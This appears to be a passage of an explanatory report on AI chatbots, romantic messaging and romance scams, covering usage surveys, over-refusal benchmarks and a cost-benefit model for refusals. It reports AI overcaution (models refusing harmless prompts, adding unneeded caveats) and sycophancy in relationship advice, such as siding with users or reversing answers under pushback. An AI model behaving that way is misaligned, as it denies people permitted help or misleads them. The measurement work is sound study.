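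An outside reviewer may not be able to help her either. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media companies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content needed for an independent review.

Providers have a good reason to keep some of their evidence secret, because a full explanation would show scammers how to avoid detection. But providers could still tell a banned user which rule they think she broke and whether the evidence came from her messages, her payment details or a link to another account. A translator, for example, could then explain that she shares a company card with her colleagues, and a human reviewer could check her story against the secret evidence.

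Providers could also let people download their conversations after a ban. In November, several users said they had lost access to years of chats and work. A scammer would gain little from a download, since he already has his targets' messages in WhatsApp, but an honest translator could use it to finish her clients' letters.

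## What honest users lose when models refuse

A translator who is wrongly banned can lose years of letters, but most people will never be wrongly banned. A refusal does less harm, but it can happen to anyone who asks a chatbot for help with a message. Researchers have good figures for how often models refuse harmless requests in general, but they know much less about how many people want help with romantic messages or how much it helps them.

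### How many people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 1 million Claude conversations from March and April, or about 639,000 after keeping only unique users. In roughly 6 percent of those, users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Relationships accounted for 12 percent of the advice conversations, which is about 4,500, or 0.7 percent of the 639,000. The study counted questions such as how to talk to a crush, but it would usually have missed people who knew what they wanted to say and only needed help wording it.

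An article from United Nations University about OpenAI's 2025 usage study puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play at 0.4 percent. ChatGPT was handling over 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9 percent is more than 47 million a day. Many of these had nothing to do with romance, and OpenAI may have counted some love letters as writing instead. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, also uses broad topics such as writing, which could include both love letters and job application letters.

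Dating companies pay for many of the surveys that cover dating directly. Match found that 26 percent of single Americans, and nearly half of Gen Z singles, used AI in their dating lives. Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%* reports that the overall share rose 333 percent in a year, so it must have been about 6 percent the year before. In February 2026 the matchmaking service Arrows got a much higher figure. According to Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey*, 54 percent of 1,008 American singles had used AI for some part of dating, which could include planning a date. Men more often used it for pickup lines, and women for analysing chats.

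Match Group surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 in April and May 2026. In *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*, the company reports that 64 percent could see AI helping their dating and 27 percent thought it might help them keep a conversation going. Axios (2026) described the 64 percent as people who say AI helps, which makes it sound as though they had all tried it. Forty-seven percent of the singles viewed AI in romance negatively, and Match Group had no reason to invent that result because it is adding AI to its apps.

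The results of these surveys vary too much to give a reliable total, but they make it likely that millions of Americans have asked a chatbot for help with dating and that few want a romantic relationship with one. Axios also cites a Pew Research survey of more than 5,000 adults, in which only 4 percent used chatbots for companionship.

### Whether the help works

People can use a tool without getting much from it. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 dating-app users by Bloomberg Intelligence, which doesn't run a dating service, nearly half said AI made no difference to creating a profile or talking to matches (Fortune, 2025). Gen Z users were more uncomfortable than older ones with using AI for these tasks, even though Match found that many of them use it.

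There is little experimental evidence on whether AI help leads to better dates or relationships. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues doesn't show whether one polished reply would help a shy woman get a second date, because its conversations were platonic and the chatbot wrote its side without human involvement. For now, the claim that AI help improves relationships rests mostly on users' own accounts.

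A model can also help badly. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of all guidance conversations. It sometimes sided with the user against a partner after hearing only one account, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. An AI grader judged the conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain. In a test where models continued real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. One user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were fine but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

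The effect on the recipient is also uncertain. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, describe evidence about recipients as the scarcest kind. They released survey data from Fledge.Love, a dating platform run by a company that employs some of them. Labeling a test message as written with AI help makes the sender seem less warm, but hearing someone you love admit to using AI is a very different situation.

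In the posts that Wang and Luppi collected, partners reacted badly to confessions of AI use far more often than they reacted well, though some found it reassuring that the sender wanted to "get it right". By contrast, most participants in the interview study *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her, because it felt so warm.

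Much of the difference comes from who was sampled. People who feel betrayed have more reason to post about it, and everyone in the interview study had used AI for such advice themselves. The kind of help probably matters too, since the mother got advice on how to approach her daughter, while many of the angry partners had been sent text written by a chatbot. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026), which analysed 2,716 posts and comments about AI on Reddit's dating forum, found that people also argued about what happens when a match meets someone who is nothing like their texts.

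How the sender admits to using AI may also matter. *How to Disclose?* (2026) tested this with crowdfunding appeals and found that people were more willing to pledge money if the disclosure sounded authentic. Authenticity seemed to make readers less suspicious of the creator's claims about AI, and so more confident in the creator's competence. This is only weak evidence about love letters, because crowdfunding creators are asking strangers for money.

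### Who loses most from a refusal

Tests of over-refusal count prompts rather than people, so they don't show whether disabled users are refused more often than others. The argument that refusals hurt some groups more depends on what people in those groups can do instead. If a chatbot won't write a joke about cereal for a fluent, confident man, he can write one himself. Someone who learned English as an adult may have to send a reply that sounds colder than she feels. A person with severe social anxiety may not reply at all, and may be too embarrassed to show the messages to a friend.

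There is a little evidence about these alternatives. Anthropic reports that only 22 percent of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying so. Some people with serious problems told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. In Match Group's survey, 60 percent of singles went to friends for deeper personal advice and 20 percent went to AI. For most people a refusal is therefore an inconvenience, and the serious losses probably fall on a minority who have nobody else to ask.

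Novelists and fraud trainers have a different problem because they need text a scammer could use. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that, among refused test prompts whose type two AI classifiers agreed on, about 92 percent asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan then rewrote 265 such requests that models sometimes refused, asking instead for an explanation of the same topic. Models always answered 263 of the rewritten versions. A fraud trainer can therefore expect a good explanation of how romance scams work, but may have more trouble getting a realistic letter for cashiers to practise on.

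A refusal could do the most damage to a scam victim. Someone who pastes in a demand for a withdrawal fee and asks what it means may be about to pay. If a filter blocks the conversation because it contains a scam message, the victim loses a warning that could have saved thousands of dollars. OpenAI reports that when one of its investigators pasted in a screenshot of a text from fake TikTok recruiters, ChatGPT identified it as a scam.

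OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams, which would make people seeking this help very common. But OpenAI calls the figure its "current estimate" and publishes no method or underlying counts. It doesn't explain whether the ratio compares people, conversations or messages, which matters because one scam worker may send hundreds of messages while a worried target sends one. Three is also the top of a range, and the true ratio could be lower still if OpenAI missed scammers who asked only for translations. Even if the ratio were one to one, a provider would have as many users who need warnings about scams as it has scammers.

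### How researchers measure over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect prompts that look dangerous but aren't, then count how many a model declines. XSTest, published in 2023, has 250 of them, including one about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger collection, including a hard set of more than 1,300 prompts. FalseReject, published in 2025, has prompts that are even harder for most models.

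In August 2026 Jordan ran these tests on six models. Two AI judges from other companies had to agree before an answer counted as a refusal.

| Harmless prompts refused | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
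| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now so easy that the models score nearly the same on it. Their scores still differ on harder tests, but the creators of those tests chose prompts likely to cause mistakes, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users experience.

The table covers only refusals the model wrote itself. A separate filter stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering another 17.4 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, that filter accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. A user who sees only that the request failed may blame the model when the filter blocked it. Asking again doesn't help much, since Jordan found that a prompt refused once was usually refused again.

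Anthropic's own tests give far lower rates. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34 percent on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rates of the models listed, at 0.59 percent through the API and 1.54 percent on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it uses in production, so the tests would have missed the kind of block that accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests.

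The system card also reports tests of Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt containing safety instructions. The prompt cut the share of harmful requests that the model helped with from 5.3 to 0.5 percent, and it raised over-refusal only slightly, from zero to 0.34 percent.

Models can also annoy honest users without refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats", while also handling harmful requests more safely. People who ask for a flirtatious text should therefore get an added paragraph about authenticity less often than they did a year ago.

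An average refusal rate can hide a subject on which a model refuses almost everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts 91.7 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7 percent of the time. There were only 12 such prompts, each asked five times, but the Opus 4.7 rate is far above any average in the table.

None of these tests has a separate score for romantic messages or invented personas. Some of the larger sets may contain a few such prompts, but a model could refuse them all and still score very well overall. Anthropic tests requests for networks of fictitious citizens, but as part of its work on political influence campaigns, where the right response is to decline. Nobody can tell from the published scores how often a current model refuses the shy woman. A useful test would include dating replies, apologies,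 fictional love letters and scam examples for training, with some requests written in the imperfect English of real users.

### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to reduce the trade-off by changing what it rewards in training. Its older method taught a model to either answer a request fully or refuse it. This worked poorly when the user's intention was unclear, because the same question could get a full answer or a refusal depending on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The new method evaluates the model's answer rather than the user's intention.

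The model first learns from examples of three responses: a full answer, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, and other models score each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, on scales from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = h × s

In the earlier example, a user who is at home asks for a message saying he is stranded in Istanbul. A convincing message might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An offer to write an honest request for help with his rent might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. These scores are invented, but they illustrate why the training favours an honest alternative over a bare refusal.

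Yuan and colleagues tested the safe-completion method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than the older o3's on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this method. Human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal version's.

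The prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and private data, and there was no separate result for romance scams. The method also works better for some dangers than others. A model can describe car thieves' methods in general terms without giving instructions, but a joke about cereal has no dangerous detail to remove. The joke's safety score should be close to 1 whoever asks for it, so the training teaches the model to write it, which helps the shy woman but makes no difference to the scam worker.

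According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a refusal can depend on information from outside the request. OpenAI doesn't mention romance scams here, but the same approach could let a model stay generous with most people who want a love letter. An honest person flagged by mistake would get more refusals and might never find out why.

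### When a refusal does more good than harm

Whether a model should refuse a suspicious request depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the request comes from a scammer, C the loss to an honest user who gets refused, H the harm the scam does, and u the share of that harm which the refusal prevents. Refusing prevents uH of harm if the user is a scammer and costs C if the user is honest. On average it does more good than harm when p × u × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

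p / (1 − p) > C / (u × H)

Suppose a refusal costs an honest user $5 and a scam does $5,000 of harm. If refusing prevents 1 percent of that harm, it saves $50 when the user is a scammer. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the odds of a scam exceed 5 to 50, or a probability of about 9.1 percent.

| Share of the harm a refusal prevents | Refuse if the chance of a scam is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% |
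| 1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |

The hypothetical filter described earlier was correct for 4.3 percent of the requests it flagged. At that rate, the break-even point is a refusal that prevents about 2.2 percent of the harm, so the model should help if a refusal prevents 1 percent and refuse if it prevents 10 percent.

Nobody has measured how much harm a model prevents by refusing to write a single friendly reply, but the amount is probably tiny. If a scam takes two hundred such replies, each contributes 0.5 percent of the harm on average, and the scam worker can get most of them from colleagues, old scripts or another company's model. A refusal would prevent much more harm in an automated scam like Date Bait, because the target would have nobody to talk to if the model stopped replying.

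Judging all two hundred replies together doesn't by itself justify a stricter rule. An honest user who is refused all of them also loses two hundred times as much, so the threshold for refusing stays the same if each refusal prevents an equal share of the harm. It falls only if refusing all the replies prevents more harm than the separate refusals would add up to. That could happen if a scam worker can easily replace one reply but gives up on a target when he has to write them all himself.

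The other numbers are uncertain too. The average loss in the romance fraud complaints filed with the FBI was about $40,000, far more than $5,000. But H should be the average harm across everyone the scammer writes to, and most targets never pay. If one in twenty lost $40,000, H would be $2,000, and at a 4.3 percent chance of a scam, a refusal would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 5 percent of the harm.

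Honest users' losses also vary widely. A refusal might cost victims an average of $1,000 when they want help understanding a demand for money. Even if refusing a scammer prevented 10 percent of a $5,000 loss, or $500, the model should help unless more than two-thirds of the people sending such requests were scammers.

### The case for more caution

Supporters of stricter refusals can accept this rule but dispute the numbers, because romance scam victims lose more than money. They lose someone they loved and have to accept that this person never existed. Gressel and colleagues told their volunteers on the last day that "Jairam" was an AI, then asked what they had liked and disliked about the conversations. Scam victims get no such explanation and may be too ashamed to tell their family what happened. Some stop trusting other people, and some consider suicide.

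Including these harms can change the answer. If they are as bad as losing another $20,000, H rises from $5,000 to $25,000. If a refusal prevents 1 percent of the harm, the threshold then drops from 9.1 to 2.0 percent, so the model should refuse the requests the filter flagged. The total would be higher if it included harm to the captives in the compounds, since every successful scam helps fund the business that holds them.

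The rule also doesn't account for who bears each loss. An honest user chose to use a chatbot and can still write the message without it, but the target of a scam never agreed to take a risk so that strangers could get help with romantic messages. Many people think it is worse to help someone inflict a serious harm than to deny many people a small benefit, even if the benefits add up to more.

Providers should also be wary of assuming that their refusals achieve nothing. Each can argue that a scammer would go to a competitor, but if they all act on that argument, none of them will refuse. If the largest providers all became stricter, scammers would have to use smaller models, though those may be good enough for writing good-morning messages.

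Honest users also suffer losses that aren't financial. If the shy woman sends a cold reply and never hears from the man again, $5 is a poor estimate of her loss from the refusal. With a loss of $50 and the higher figure for the scam's harm, the threshold would rise from 2.0 to 16.7 percent, and the model should help her after all.
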